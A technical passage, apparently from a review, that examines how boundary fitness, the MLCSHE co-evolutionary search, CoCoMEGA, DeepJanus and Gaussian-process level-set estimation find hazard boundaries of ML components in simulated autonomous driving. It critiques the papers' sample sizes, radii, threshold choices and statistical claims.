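| Cases evaluated | Unsafe cases | 95% interval for the unsafe share | Boundary fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0–79% | 0.771 |
| 10 | 1 | 2–40% | 0.338 |
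| 100 | 31 | 23–41% | 0.340 |
| 100 | 10 | 6–17% | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0 | 0–28% | 0.197 |
| 100 | 0 | 0–4% | 0.111 |

The second and third rows have almost the same score for opposite reasons. In the second row, one case in ten is unsafe, so the estimate matches the threshold exactly, but ten runs are too few to trust it. In the third, 31 cases in a hundred are unsafe, and the region is well explored and clearly on the unsafe side. A developer would want to run more simulations around the second row's case and none around the third's, but the score alone does not distinguish them. Reporting n and p̂ with the score would distinguish them without any extra simulations.

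### How many neighbours a score demands

A low score requires a narrow interval, and a narrow interval requires many runs. Sharifi and colleagues do not give the numbers, but they follow from the formulas. With a threshold of 0.1, a fitness of F means that neither limit may be further than d = 0.9 × F from 0.1. If the interval is roughly centred on the threshold, its half-width is about z × √(0.1 × 0.9/n), so

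n ≈ 1.96² × 0.09 / d².

For a fitness of 0.10, d is 0.09 and n is about 43. The approximation is rough for small samples because the Wilson interval is lopsided when the share is near zero, so the last two columns use the exact interval.

| Boundary fitness | Approximate number of neighbours | Fewest that can suffice | Needed if exactly 10% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43 | 35 | 73 |
| 0.05 | 171 | 165 | 236 |
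| 0.03 | 474 | 475 | 585 |
| 0.01 | about 4,300 | about 4,300 | about 4,600 |

Halving the score takes roughly four times as many neighbours. The two exact columns differ because the Wilson interval extends further above a low share than below it. If exactly 10% of the neighbours are unsafe, the upper limit is too far from the threshold. A slightly safer neighbourhood, with two unsafe neighbours in 35, has an interval better centred on the threshold and reaches a score of 0.10 with half as many neighbours. In small samples, the score therefore favours cases slightly on the safe side of the boundary.

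Each search by Sharifi and colleagues had about 1,300 simulations, too few to reach a fitness below 0.01. Even if all of them had fallen into a single neighbourhood, the best possible fitness would have been about 0.018. Sharifi reports that no method found a case below 0.01 and attributes this to the simulation budget. Finding one such case would need 4,300 runs, which would take 15 days at five minutes each.

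### Safe regions that look like the boundary

The last row of the table of invented neighbourhoods shows a more serious problem. A hundred safe runs and no unsafe ones suggest that the case is well inside the safe region, yet its fitness is 0.111, a third of the score for the neighbourhood with one unsafe case in ten. The share cannot fall below zero, so on the safe side it can never be further than p_th from the threshold. Once a completely safe neighbourhood contains enough runs, its fitness settles at

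p_th / (1 − p_th),

which is 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 for a threshold of 0.1. Sixteen safe runs are enough to reach this value, and more runs don't change it.

A cut-off above 0.111 therefore admits cases that have no unsafe neighbours. Sharifi and colleagues count the cases that each search finds below several cut-offs, including 0.15 and 0.20. Ten safe neighbours are enough to pass the 0.20 cut-off, and thirteen are enough for 0.15. They set the upper limit at 0.20 because they consider higher values too far from the boundary to be of interest, but on the safe side of the boundary this limit excludes only regions with very few runs. The counts at cut-offs of 0.10 and below are better evidence of whether a search has found the boundary, because a neighbourhood needs at least one unsafe case to pass them.

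Lower thresholds make the problem worse. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.05, the case near the boundary scored 0.105. A case with 35 safe neighbours and no unsafe ones would score 0.053, so the formula would rank it closer to the boundary. At a threshold of 0.01, a well-explored safe region scores 0.010, which makes it look almost exactly on the boundary. One remedy is to accept a case only if its neighbourhood contains both safe and unsafe runs. Another is to compare the shares as ratios, so that zero is far from 1%.

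### A search does not draw its samples at random

The Wilson interval assumes that the n neighbours are independent random draws from the neighbourhood, as Sharifi and colleagues state. A search violates this assumption by design, because it produces new cases by altering and recombining those that scored well. The runs in a neighbourhood therefore cluster around a few successful ancestors.

Variants that cluster in one part of the neighbourhood can bias the estimate. In the earlier example of a car braking with constant deceleration, about 17% of the neighbourhood of delays between 1.15 and 1.35 seconds is unsafe. If a search generates 100 variants of a promising delay and all of them lie between 1.15 and 1.30 seconds, every one is safe. The estimated unsafe share is then zero and the interval ends at 3.7%, far below the true 17%. Adding more variants from the same range would narrow the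 interval without correcting the estimate.

Even when the estimate is right on average, related cases carry less information than independent ones. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A hundred neighbours in ten clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, carry as much information as about 18 independent ones. If ten of the hundred are unsafe, the fitness should then be about 0.24 instead of 0.083.

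Selecting the cases with the best (lowest) scores adds another error, because the search will tend to keep cases whose neighbours happened to give a mixture of results that lowers the score. Even when the draws are random, about one in twenty 95% intervals misses the true share. Among 1,300 scored cases, that would be around 65 misses, probably in groups because the neighbourhoods overlap.

The score can still guide a search, which needs only a rough indication of where to look next. But a fitness of 0.05 at the end of a search is not a statistical guarantee. To obtain one, the developers would have to draw fresh random neighbours for each case they intend to rely on. With 73 neighbours per case, confirming 20 cases would take 1,460 runs, more than the search that found them.

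### Choosing the radius

The radius affects both where the boundary appears to lie and how many runs support each estimate. In the braking car example, the only variable is the delay, and its true limit is 1.32 seconds. In a neighbourhood of radius r, a tenth of the delays exceed that limit when the centre is at 1.32 − 0.8r. The last column of the table assumes 1,300 runs spread evenly over delays from zero to three seconds.

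| Radius | Delay at which 10% of neighbours are unsafe | Runs in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1.30 s | 17 |
| 0.1 s | 1.24 s | 87 |
| 0.5 s | 0.92 s | 433 |

A wide radius moves the apparent boundary well into the safe region. This makes a safety monitor err on the side of caution, but the size of the error depends on the radius, which the developers may have chosen for statistical convenience. The narrow radius places the boundary almost correctly but leaves only 17 runs per neighbourhood. A score below 0.111 requires at least 25 runs, so with 17 no case could be distinguished from a safe one.

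With 29 numbers, the shortage is much greater. A rough calculation, again with five categories and 24 quantities, assumes three kinds of road curve, three times of day, seven kinds of weather and two labels for each object, and ignores the rule that box edges must be in the right order. Among 1,300 random cases, a typical case would have about 0.01 neighbours within a radius of 0.1, five within 0.2 and 60 within 0.3. A random sample would need a radius of nearly 0.3 to include the 35 neighbours required for a fitness of 0.10. At that distance, a neighbour can have different weather and also quantities that differ by an average of 40% of their range, so such neighbours provide little information about the case at the centre.

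A guided search can use a smaller radius because it places its cases close together, but this clustering makes the interval less reliable. It also makes searches harder to compare, because a search that concentrates on one small area puts more cases in each neighbourhood and narrows its intervals. Its scores then improve even if it reveals nothing about the rest of the boundary.

Sharifi and colleagues state the threshold, the number of runs and the cut-offs, but they do not state the radius in their paper, and Sharifi does not state it in the thesis's account of the experiment. Without the radius, a reader cannot tell whether a case "near the boundary" has the same weather and nearly the same boxes as its unsafe neighbours, and would have to look for it in the published code.

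### What a threshold of 10% means

Sharifi and colleagues leave the threshold to an expert in the application, and give no reason for their own choice of 0.1. This figure is a share of the cases within a small neighbourhood, where every case counts equally, whether a real detector would produce it often or never. It therefore does not mean that the car may violate its safety requirement in one drive out of ten.

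To get from this share to a rate of violations, one also has to know how often the car enters the region:

violations per drive ≈ chance of entering the region × chance of a violation there.

If the car enters a region once in 10,000 drives and violates the requirement in 10% of those drives, the region contributes one violation per 100,000 drives. The 10% rate equals the share of sampled cases that are unsafe only if the car's actual cases are distributed over the region in the same way as the sampled ones. An error model could supply a more realistic distribution.

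The same relation can be used to set the threshold. Suppose the developers can accept one violation per million drives from a given type of situation, and the car meets that situation once per thousand drives. The threshold should then be 0.001. The acceptable rate depends on the requirement. A gap that briefly falls to 1.4 m behind a stopped car is a violation but seldom causes an injury, so a threshold of 10% may be defensible. That threshold would be hard to defend for a requirement not to hit pedestrians. Regulators and the people responsible for the vehicle's safety should decide how much harm is acceptable, and engineers have to estimate how often the situation occurs.

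Simulation time limits how strict the threshold can be. Estimating a share of 0.001 to within 0.0005 takes about 15,000 neighbours, which is 52 days of simulation for one neighbourhood at five minutes per run. With 1,300 runs in a single neighbourhood, the lowest share that can be estimated to within half its own value is about 1.2%. A threshold of 10% is therefore close to the strictest that Sharifi and colleagues could practically measure in more than a few neighbourhoods, whether or not it suits the requirement.

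The effect of changing the threshold depends on how rare bad conditions are. If the deceleration in the braking example is equally likely to take any value from 5 to 7 m/s², tightening the threshold from 10% to 0.1% reduces the longest acceptable delay only from 1.12 to 1.07 seconds, because the deceleration never falls below 5 m/s². If the deceleration instead follows a bell curve with the same average and spread, the same change reduces the limit from 1.14 to 0.79 seconds. The two versions give nearly the same limit at the 10% threshold, so telling them apart requires data on how often the road is unusually slippery, or thousands of runs close to the boundary.

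## Searching scenarios and component outputs as two populations

An evolutionary search can use boundary fitness to decide which cases to simulate next. It keeps the cases that scored well, makes altered copies of them and simulates the copies. Sharifi and colleagues use a less common version, MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), which evolves scenarios and detector outputs as two separate populations and scores them in pairs. In their experiment, MLCSHE usually found a larger number of distinct cases near the hazard boundary than an ordinary evolutionary search, though part of this advantage may come from the way boundary fitness counts neighbours.

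### From one population to two

A genetic algorithm, the standard kind of evolutionary search, starts with a population of random cases. The program simulates and scores each case, then chooses parents, often by drawing a few cases at random and taking the best one. Crossover builds a child from two parents by taking some numbers from one and the rest from the other. Mutation then changes some of the child's numbers at random. The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

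Crossover can easily break up a good combination. Suppose one parent pairs a fast approach to a stopped van with a just-in-time detection. A child may inherit the speed from this parent and a much later detection from a parent with a slow approach. The child is then far inside the unsafe region, and the search may discard the fast approach along with it.

Cooperative co-evolution, which Potter and De Jong proposed in 1994, divides a problem between several populations. In MLCSHE, one population holds scenarios and the other holds sequences of detector outputs. A scenario cannot run without outputs, so the program pairs it with sequences from the other population and gives each pair a joint score. Because the scenario's own score comes from these joint scores, a good scenario can survive being paired with a bad sequence.

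The division is uneven, since 22 of the 29 numbers describe outputs. Developers could also split the outputs into one population for each of the two objects. Every run would then combine members of three populations instead of two, leaving more combinations to try.

### Partners and joint scores

The braking example shows why the choice of partners matters. The scenario is a speed, and the component's behaviour is a delay. The table uses a simple joint score, the difference in seconds between the delay and the longest safe delay at that speed, so lower scores are closer to the boundary.

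| Speed | Delay of 0.3 s | Delay of 1.2 s | Delay of 2.9 s | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.72 | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.55 |
| 15 m/s | 1.02 | 0.12 | 1.58 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 20 m/s | 0.04 | 0.94 | 2.64 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

Each of the three speeds is close to the boundary when paired with the right delay. If the program ranked speeds by their average scores, 15 m/s would come first, and later generations would drift towards medium speeds and lose both ends of the curve. MLCSHE avoids this by giving each scenario and each output sequence the best joint score it has achieved with any partner.

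Using only one partner would cause a similar problem. If that partner were a delay of 1.2 seconds, speeds of 10 and 20 m/s would both look poor. Trying every partner would be safest, but it would take too many simulations. MLCSHE therefore keeps a small archive of partners from each population and makes sure they differ from one another.

Sharifi and colleagues considered a more refined archive method called iCCEA, which keeps a partner only if it changes how the members of the other population rank. They rejected it because choosing which partners to keep can require additional simulations, and the computing time grows with the cube of the archive's size.

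### The MLCSHE algorithm

The search works as follows, with the settings from the experiment:

1. The program creates ten random scenarios and ten random output sequences. In the first generation every scenario meets every output sequence, which makes 100 pairs.
2. It simulates each pair that it has not run before. It stores the verdict together with the scenario and the detector's inputs and outputs.
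3. It recalculates the boundary fitness of every stored case, including old ones, because a new run may be a neighbour of an old case.
4. It gives each scenario and each output sequence the lowest boundary fitness among the stored cases that contain it.
5. It builds a new archive of up to three partners from each population. The best member goes in first. The program then draws other members at random and admits those at least 0.4 away from every partner already in the archive.
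6. It breeds children within each population. Crossover swaps individual numbers between two parents, and mutation adds random noise to quantities and picks new options for categories. A repair function corrects invalid values, such as a box edge outside the image.
7. It combines the children with the archived members to form the next populations. Every scenario then meets every archived output sequence, and every output sequence meets every archived scenario. If an archive has fewer partners than a chosen minimum, the program adds random ones. The search then returns to step 2.
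8. When the budget runs out, the program removes every case whose fitness is above a chosen cut-off. It then thins out the remaining cases so that any two are more than a chosen distance apart.

Using archives saves many simulations. If each population has ten children and three archived members, running every pair would take 169 simulations, whereas pairing each member only with the other population's archive takes at most 69. The program may already have run some of these pairs, so a budget of 1,300 simulations lasts roughly 20 generations.

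Archived members pass into the next generation unchanged. To compensate, Sharifi and colleagues set the mutation rate to its maximum of 1.0.

The number of cases left after step 8 can depend on the order in which the program thins them out. Suppose three cases lie in a row, 0.08 apart, and the required separation is 0.1. A program that starts with the middle case must drop the other two, but one that starts at either end keeps two. The paper leaves the order to the published code.

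### The experiment

Sharifi and colleagues tested MLCSHE on Pylot's obstacle detector in CARLA, with the requirement to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front and a threshold probability of 0.1. They compared it with a single-population genetic algorithm and with random search, which generates cases without using earlier results. Each method ran ten times, with about 1,300 simulations per run, and all three used the same boundary fitness.

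Sharifi and colleagues found no existing method for the same problem to compare with theirs. The closest was DeepJanus, by Riccio and Tonella, which searches for pairs of similar inputs that lead to different behaviour. Sharifi and colleagues excluded it because it works on one given component, and because a region that is safe by the probabilistic definition can still contain a single unsafe case next to a safe one.

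They measure success by the number of distinct boundary cases left after step 8. The table gives the average per search at a separation of 0.1.

| Cut-off for boundary fitness | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 166.8 | 66.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 247.5 | 82.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.20 | 315.4 | 94.1 | 19.0 |

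At a cut-off of 0.10, MLCSHE found two and a half times as many cases as the genetic algorithm. At 0.05 they found the same number, and at 0.03 only the genetic algorithm found any. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because completely safe neighbourhoods can pass cut-offs above 0.111.

At a cut-off of 0.10, MLCSHE still found more cases than the genetic algorithm when the cases had to be further apart. With a separation of 0.2, it found 57.5 cases and the genetic algorithm found 18.8. With a separation of 0.3, the counts were 17.9 and 8.0. At both separations, every MLCSHE search found more cases than every genetic search, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

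The evidence at 0.05 is less clear than the paper's text suggests. Sharifi and colleagues report significance at the 1% level for separations of 0.2 and 0.3, but their table gives a p-value of 0.049 for 0.2, which is significant only at the 5% level. They also write that MLCSHE's advantage was always large, but the effect size for the tied result at a separation of 0.1 is 0.51, where 0.5 means no difference.

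MLCSHE started slowly because pairing every scenario with every component output in the first generation used 100 simulations. After a fifth of the budget, it was ahead of the genetic algorithm at cut-offs of 0.05 and above, except for the tie. The genetic algorithm's counts soon levelled off, while MLCSHE's were still rising when the budget ended, so a larger budget would probably have widened the gap.

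### Low scores require crowded neighbourhoods

The result at 0.03 mainly reflects how tightly the genetic algorithm packed its cases together, rather than how close it came to the boundary. A fitness of 0.03 requires at least 475 neighbours, so each of the genetic algorithm's 12 best cases had more than a third of the entire search within its neighbourhood. Sharifi and colleagues similarly suggest that the genetic algorithm is better at exploiting one region and MLCSHE at finding different ones, and they consider the 12 cases too concentrated to be useful for a safety monitor.

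The same reasoning casts doubt on the comparison with random search, whose near-zero counts led Sharifi and colleagues to conclude that the problem is too hard for it. Random search spreads its cases over the whole space, and a fitness of 0.10 requires at least 35 neighbours. A case exactly on the boundary could therefore score poorly because random search had run too few others nearby, so the low counts do not show how many of its cases were near the boundary.

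MLCSHE has the opposite advantage, because its cases share partners. Its first generation contains only random scenarios and random outputs, so evolution has not yet had any effect. Yet each of the 100 cases has the same scenario as nine others and the same outputs as another nine. The size of this effect follows from the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of neighbours, with five categories and 24 quantities:

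| Relation between two random cases | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Same scenario, different outputs | 0.24 |
| Same outputs, different scenario | 0.25 |
| Nothing in common | 0.49 |

Sharing a partner halves the distance between two cases. After the first generation, an MLCSHE case has on average about four neighbours within a distance of 0.2, whereas a case among 100 independent random ones has about 0.4 such neighbours.

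Shared partners also help MLCSHE in the final count. If the neighbourhood radius is large enough, cases about 0.24 apart can be neighbours and improve one another's scores, while still counting as distinct at a separation of 0.1, and mostly at 0.2. How much this contributed to the results depends on the radius, which is not stated.

A control experiment would show how much of the lead comes from sharing. A program could draw 36 random scenarios and 36 random output sequences and simulate all 1,296 pairs, with no selection or breeding. A typical case would then have about 20 neighbours within 0.2, compared with five in an ordinary random search of the same size. If this version found nearly as many boundary cases as MLCSHE, evolution would explain little of the lead. Finding almost none would mostly answer the objection that the lead comes from sharing.

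Some of the distinct cases may also be near-duplicates. A change of weather or time of day adds 0.1 to the distance, so any further difference makes two cases distinct at a separation of 0.1. With seven kinds of weather and three times of day, one dangerous situation could produce as many as 21 cases. The detector's outputs do not change with the weather in these simulations, so most of the 21 may be the same drive with only the weather or time of day changed. At a separation of 0.2, changes of weather and time of day can turn one situation into at most three cases. MLCSHE found about three times as many cases as the genetic algorithm at that separation, so such duplication is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

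A direct check would be to simulate 73 new random neighbours for each of the 20 best cases from each method, or 4,380 runs in all. The scores would then not depend on how densely each method had sampled, so the comparison with random search would be fair.

### Other differences from the genetic algorithm

Sharifi and colleagues credit MLCSHE's lead over the genetic algorithm to the division into two populations and to the variety within the archives. The two searches also had very different settings:

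| Setting | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | 10 scenarios and 10 output sequences | 60 cases |
| Mutation rate | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Crossover rate | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Partner archives with a minimum distance | yes | no |
| Source of the settings | tuning on two test problems | published recommendations |

The difference in mutation could matter a great deal. If the rate of 0.01 applies to each of the 29 numbers separately, three-quarters of the genetic algorithm's children receive no mutation. The search then mostly rearranges values from its first 60 cases, which would explain why it concentrated on a small area and leveled off early.

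Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that the settings could affect the results. They report that a higher mutation rate made the genetic algorithm behave more like random search and perform worse in preliminary tests. This partly answers the objection, but if those tests also used boundary fitness, any setting that spread the cases out would have scored lower for doing so. A stronger comparison would tune the genetic algorithm with the same care and give it its own rule for keeping cases apart.

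Sharifi and colleagues chose MLCSHE's settings on two standard test problems, OneMax and MTQ, instead of on the car, which they concede is a weakness. In OneMax, the search has to turn a string of zeros and ones into all ones. Each digit counts separately, so the best choice for one population does not depend on the other. MTQ, short for "maximum of two quadratics", has two peaks, and a search can settle on the lower one. Both problems have a single best answer, while a boundary search has to find many different cases. The settings that worked on these problems may be far from the best ones for a car.

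### How much of the boundary the search found

Nobody knows the true hazard boundary of Pylot, so the experiment cannot show whether MLCSHE's 166.8 cases cover most of it or a tiny part. Sharifi and colleagues argue that their count measures both closeness and coverage, since it includes only cases that have a low fitness and are a minimum distance apart. The count can be used to compare methods, but a method with a larger count could still have missed an entire type of danger. For example, it could have found only cases with a vehicle ahead in the same lane and missed those where a vehicle pulls out from the side.

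Researchers could measure coverage on a system with a known boundary. In the braking example, they could compare the cases that a search finds with the curve from the formula. A simple simulator with five or six variables would be a harder test, but a fine grid could still map most of its boundary. Poor coverage on these systems would be a clear warning that the search may also cover the boundary poorly in 29 dimensions, though good coverage would not guarantee that it works there.

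Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one driving system in one simulator, and only in urban driving. They expect the boundary to be simpler on highways. They also expect MLCSHE's advantage to grow with the size of the search space, because it was designed for problems with many dimensions. This is plausible, but they did not vary the number of dimensions. They add that encoding scenarios and outputs differently could change how well each method works.

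The search does not show why its cases are dangerous. Sharifi and colleagues answer that an explanation would require tracing how the rest of the car uses each output, and that the violations are real whether or not engineers can interpret them. The violations did occur in the simulated drives, but the list of 167 cases does not give their cause, which an engineer needs to know to improve the planner.

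Sharifi reports the same experiment with the same result tables in his thesis, so the thesis is not a second test. The code and detailed results are public, so other groups can repeat the searches or rescore the stored cases.

### CoCoMEGA

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoMEGA, a later method that tests how a car's behaviour changes when its surroundings change. It is a second example of co-evolution, without the complication of neighbour counts. The study is not fully independent of the one on MLCSHE, because Lionel Briand worked on both.

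CoCoMEGA uses metamorphic testing, a technique for cases in which nobody can state the correct result in advance. The tester runs a scenario and an altered version of it, then checks whether the behaviour changed as expected. For example, a car should slow down if a pedestrian appears in front of it, even when it is hard to say exactly how fast the car should drive.

One population contains scenarios and the other contains alterations, such as adding a pedestrian or changing the weather. The program applies each alteration to a scenario and compares the two drives. For a rule that the car must slow down by at least 20%, the size of the violation at any moment is

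speed in the altered drive − 0.8 × speed in the original drive.

If the car drives at 10 m/s in the original and 9 m/s after the alteration, the violation is 9 − 8 = 1. The program first matches corresponding moments in the two drives, because the car may brake earlier in one than in the other. It then averages the violation over the time when the rule applies, for example while the pedestrian is near the car.

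Like MLCSHE, CoCoMEGA gives each member the best score it has achieved with any partner, and takes the partners from an archive of three members. But it does more to preserve variety. It puts the best member in the archive first, then adds the members that increase diversity the most, instead of choosing them at random. If several members of a population are very similar, only the best of them keep their scores, and the rest have little chance of breeding.

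Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines cameras and lidar, in CARLA. They compared CoCoMEGA with random search and a genetic algorithm, with 200 simulations per search and ten repeats. The genetic algorithm and CoCoMEGA had the same population size, mutation rate and crossover rate, which makes the comparison fairer than the one for MLCSHE. But the comparison still does not isolate the effect of using two populations, because the genetic algorithm lacked CoCoMEGA's measures for preserving variety.

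At a medium required separation, CoCoMEGA found an average of 3.8 distinct violations of size 1.0 or more for the rules on slowing down, compared with 1.8 for the genetic algorithm and 2.1 for random search. Across all the cut-offs tested, CoCoMEGA found 83% more than the genetic algorithm and 87% more than random search.

The genetic algorithm nearly tied with random search in the CoCoMEGA experiment, though it was far ahead in the MLCSHE experiment. In CoCoMEGA, nearby runs do not improve a case's violation score, so random search is not penalized for spreading out. The near tie fits the suspicion that boundary fitness caused much of random search's poor result in the earlier experiment, but it does not prove this, because the driving system, the goal and the budget also differed. CoCoMEGA's lead suggests that co-evolution with varied archives can help even when the score does not reward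 crowding.

Random search and the genetic algorithm sometimes found more violations than CoCoMEGA when mild violations counted but had to differ greatly from one another. Random search also produced the most widely spaced violations. Yousefizadeh and colleagues explain that pairs from two populations tend to have much in common, so co-evolutionary search naturally produces less variety than evolving each case separately. They believe their measures for preserving variety made up for this, since CoCoMEGA's violations were about as spread out as the genetic algorithm's.

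The statistical claims look stronger than they are. Yousefizadeh and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻³¹ for the overall advantage. With ten searches per method, their test cannot give an exact p-value below about 10⁻⁵ for a single comparison. They get the smaller p-values by combining the results for many cut-offs with Fisher's method, which assumes that the tests are independent. These tests are far from independent because the same ten searches supply the data for every cut-off.

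CoCoMEGA also does not look for a hazard boundary, the point where safe behaviour ends. A car violates the test's rule if it does not slow down by 20% for a pedestrian at the roadside, but it may still pass at a safe speed and distance. Yousefizadeh and colleagues do report that experts judged most of the violations to be real safety risks. Because CoCoMEGA tests one complete driving system, its results may change when developers retrain that system.

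None of the three methods found a violation of the rules that steering should stay the same when the weather changes. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that InterFuser may handle weather well. But a search limited to 200 simulations cannot rule out rare failures, and a car that steers equally badly in sun and fog would still satisfy the rules.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) continues work on this approach. Differential testing compares two versions of a system on the same tests. After retraining, developers can use it to check whether the new version behaves worse than the old one.

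## Learning the boundary from selected samples

A tester can find the boundary with fewer simulations by running each new test where earlier results leave the verdict most in doubt. Runs near the boundary help locate it more than runs far inside the safe region, which usually confirm what the tester expected. DeepJanus, an evolutionary search, applies this idea by looking for pairs of similar tests with opposite verdicts. Level-set estimation fits a statistical model to the results, and the model also predicts the outcomes of unsimulated cases.

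### DeepJanus and frontier pairs

In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) define a system's frontier as a set of pairs of similar inputs, where the system behaves correctly on one input of each pair and misbehaves on the other. They tested their tool DeepJanus on a classifier of handwritten digits and on a lane-keeping network that steers a simulated car from camera images. For the lane-keeping network, each test input is a road, drawn as a smooth curve through 10 control points.

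The search starts with roads on which the car stays in its lane. It copies each road and shifts a control point in one of the copies, which gives a pair of slightly different roads. Later generations shift more points. After each drive, the program calculates how close the car came to leaving the lane:

margin = smallest value of (w/2 − d) during the drive,

where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance of the car's centre from the middle of the lane. The margin is negative if the car left the lane.

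The search looks for pairs whose two margins have a small product. Suppose the lane is 4 m wide and the car strays by 1.5 m on one road and 1.8 m on the other. The margins are 0.5 and 0.2, and their product is 0.1. If another shift makes the car stray by 2.1 m on the second road, that margin becomes −0.1, so the product is negative and the pair is on the frontier.

A second score keeps the pairs spread out by rewarding a pair for being far from those already in an archive. It also penalizes a large difference between the pair's two roads. A new frontier pair that closely resembles an archived one can replace it only if the new pair's two roads are more alike.

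Riccio and Tonella trained two versions of the lane keeper, a poor one on a single winding road and a better one on a set that included 30 varied roads. They checked the frontier roads against US highway guidelines, which call for curves with a radius of at least 47 feet (14 m) at the car's speed of 15 mph. The poor version left its lane on 229 frontier roads, 56 of which (24%) met the guidelines. The better version left its lane on 142, and only one of those met the guidelines, exceeding the minimum radius by 11 cm.

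Nearly all of the frontier that the search found for the better network therefore lies outside the roads the car is meant to drive on. Different training data moved the frontier, so a frontier is specific to one trained network. A measure of the frontier's size gave weaker evidence. The failing roads averaged 57.2 units from a straight road for the better network and 55.6 for the poor one. This difference is not significant (p = 0.09), although the paper's text describes it as significant. The difference was significant for the roads on which the cars stayed in their lane.

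### Why a pair can lie in a mostly safe region

Developers could connect the frontier pairs to approximate the edge of the safe region. But Sharifi and colleagues object that a pair need not be near the probabilistic hazard boundary. If 3% of the cases in a region are unsafe and the threshold probability is 10%, a search can still find an unsafe case there and easily pair it with a safe neighbour, because most of its neighbours will be safe.

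Chance can also create such pairs. If every case in the region fails in 3% of its runs, single runs of two almost identical cases will have opposite verdicts about 6% of the time. A search that tries thousands of pairs will find many of these, and neither of DeepJanus's scores can distinguish them from pairs at a real border.

The tester could check a pair by simulating random neighbours. If two of 73 neighbours were unsafe, the 95% Wilson interval for the unsafe share would run from about 1% to 9.5%, with its upper end just below the 10% threshold. Checking 142 pairs this way would take more than 10,000 simulation runs. A developer who wants to repair the network may still care about an isolated failure, so the objection applies mainly to using the pairs to map the boundary.

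### Level-set estimation with a Gaussian process

Level-set estimation finds the inputs for which an unknown function exceeds a threshold, using as few measurements as possible. For a hazard boundary, the function is the violation measure f and the threshold is ε, set to zero here. The surrogates described earlier predict results to save simulation time, but here the model is the intended result, because it divides the whole space into safe and unsafe regions.

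The usual model is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown results as random quantities that are jointly bell-shaped, and assumes that similar cases tend to have similar results. The tester chooses a covariance function k, which states how strongly the results of two cases are related. After runs with results y, the prediction for a new case x has the mean and variance

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

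σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

Here m is the average result expected beforehand, K contains the covariances between all past runs, and k(x) contains the covariances between the new case and each past run. The predicted mean is a weighted combination of the past results, and nearby runs usually have the most influence. The uncertainty σ is small near past runs and grows with distance from them. If the results are noisy, the tester adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

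Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, compared several rules for choosing the next run. Their "straddle" rule picks the candidate with the highest value of

score(x) = 1.96 × σ(x) − |μ(x) − threshold|.

A high score means the predicted value is close to the threshold, very uncertain, or both. A negative score means the 95% interval around the prediction lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

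### A worked example with one variable

In the braking example, a detector that reports the obstacle one second late keeps the car safe up to 16.3 m/s. Suppose the tester does not know this limit and can only run the car at whole-number speeds from 5 to 25 m/s. The violation measure is the distance by which the car overshoots the point where it must stop, so a negative value means it stops with room to spare.

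Bryan and colleagues assume that the expected squared difference between two results grows in proportion to the distance between the inputs. With one variable and no noise, this makes the calculation easy. Between two neighbouring runs at speeds a and b, the mean is a straight line between their results, and

σ(x) = s × √((x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)).

The number s says how irregular the tester expects the function to be, and the example uses s = 5. The tester begins with the two extreme speeds. The car has 31.4 m to spare at 5 m/s and overshoots by 38.6 m at 25 m/s. The straddle rule then selects these runs:

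| Run | Speed with the highest score | Predicted overshoot | σ | Score | Actual overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 m/s | 0.1 m | 11.1 m | 21.7 | −8.2 m (safe) |
| 4 | 16 m/s | 0.3 m | 6.4 m | 12.2 | −1.2 m (safe) |
| 5 | 17 m/s | 3.3 m | 4.7 m | 6.0 | 2.6 m (unsafe) |

A straight line between the last two results crosses zero at 16.3 m/s, the correct limit. Repeatedly halving the range would have tested 15, 20 and 17.5 m/s and shown only that the limit lies between 15 and 17.5. Halving uses only whether each test passed or failed, while the Gaussian process also uses the size of each violation.

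*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos et al., 2013) uses the same kind of interval to decide when a case needs no more testing. The algorithm labels a case safe or unsafe once its whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, and leaves it undecided until then. After five runs in the example, with the multiplier of 1.96, the algorithm labels all speeds up to 14 m/s safe and all speeds from 20 m/s unsafe. The tester has run 16 and 17 m/s, so only 15, 18 and 19 m/s remain undecided. An engineer would settle these three immediately, because driving faster never shortens the stopping distance, but the model does not include this fact.

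A real simulator would make the example harder, because the gap is zero once the car hits the obstacle. Every crash then violates a 1.5 m requirement by exactly 1.5 m, so the model cannot estimate from one crash how far away the boundary is. Adding the speed of impact to the measure would help. Bryan and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared models of the early universe with observations. They predicted each model's squared error instead of its confidence level, because the level was zero for most models and did not separate poor fits from very poor ones.

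### Why the rule needs both parts

One rule is to test the case whose predicted probability of violation is closest to 50%, where the outcome is least certain. Bryan and colleagues found that this rule keeps selecting points near the first piece of boundary it finds. A predicted value exactly at the threshold gives a probability of 50% however small σ is, so the rule can keep refining a point that the tester already knows well. In the braking example with both speed and delay, it might locate the limit at one speed to the nearest millisecond and leave the rest of the curve unexplored.

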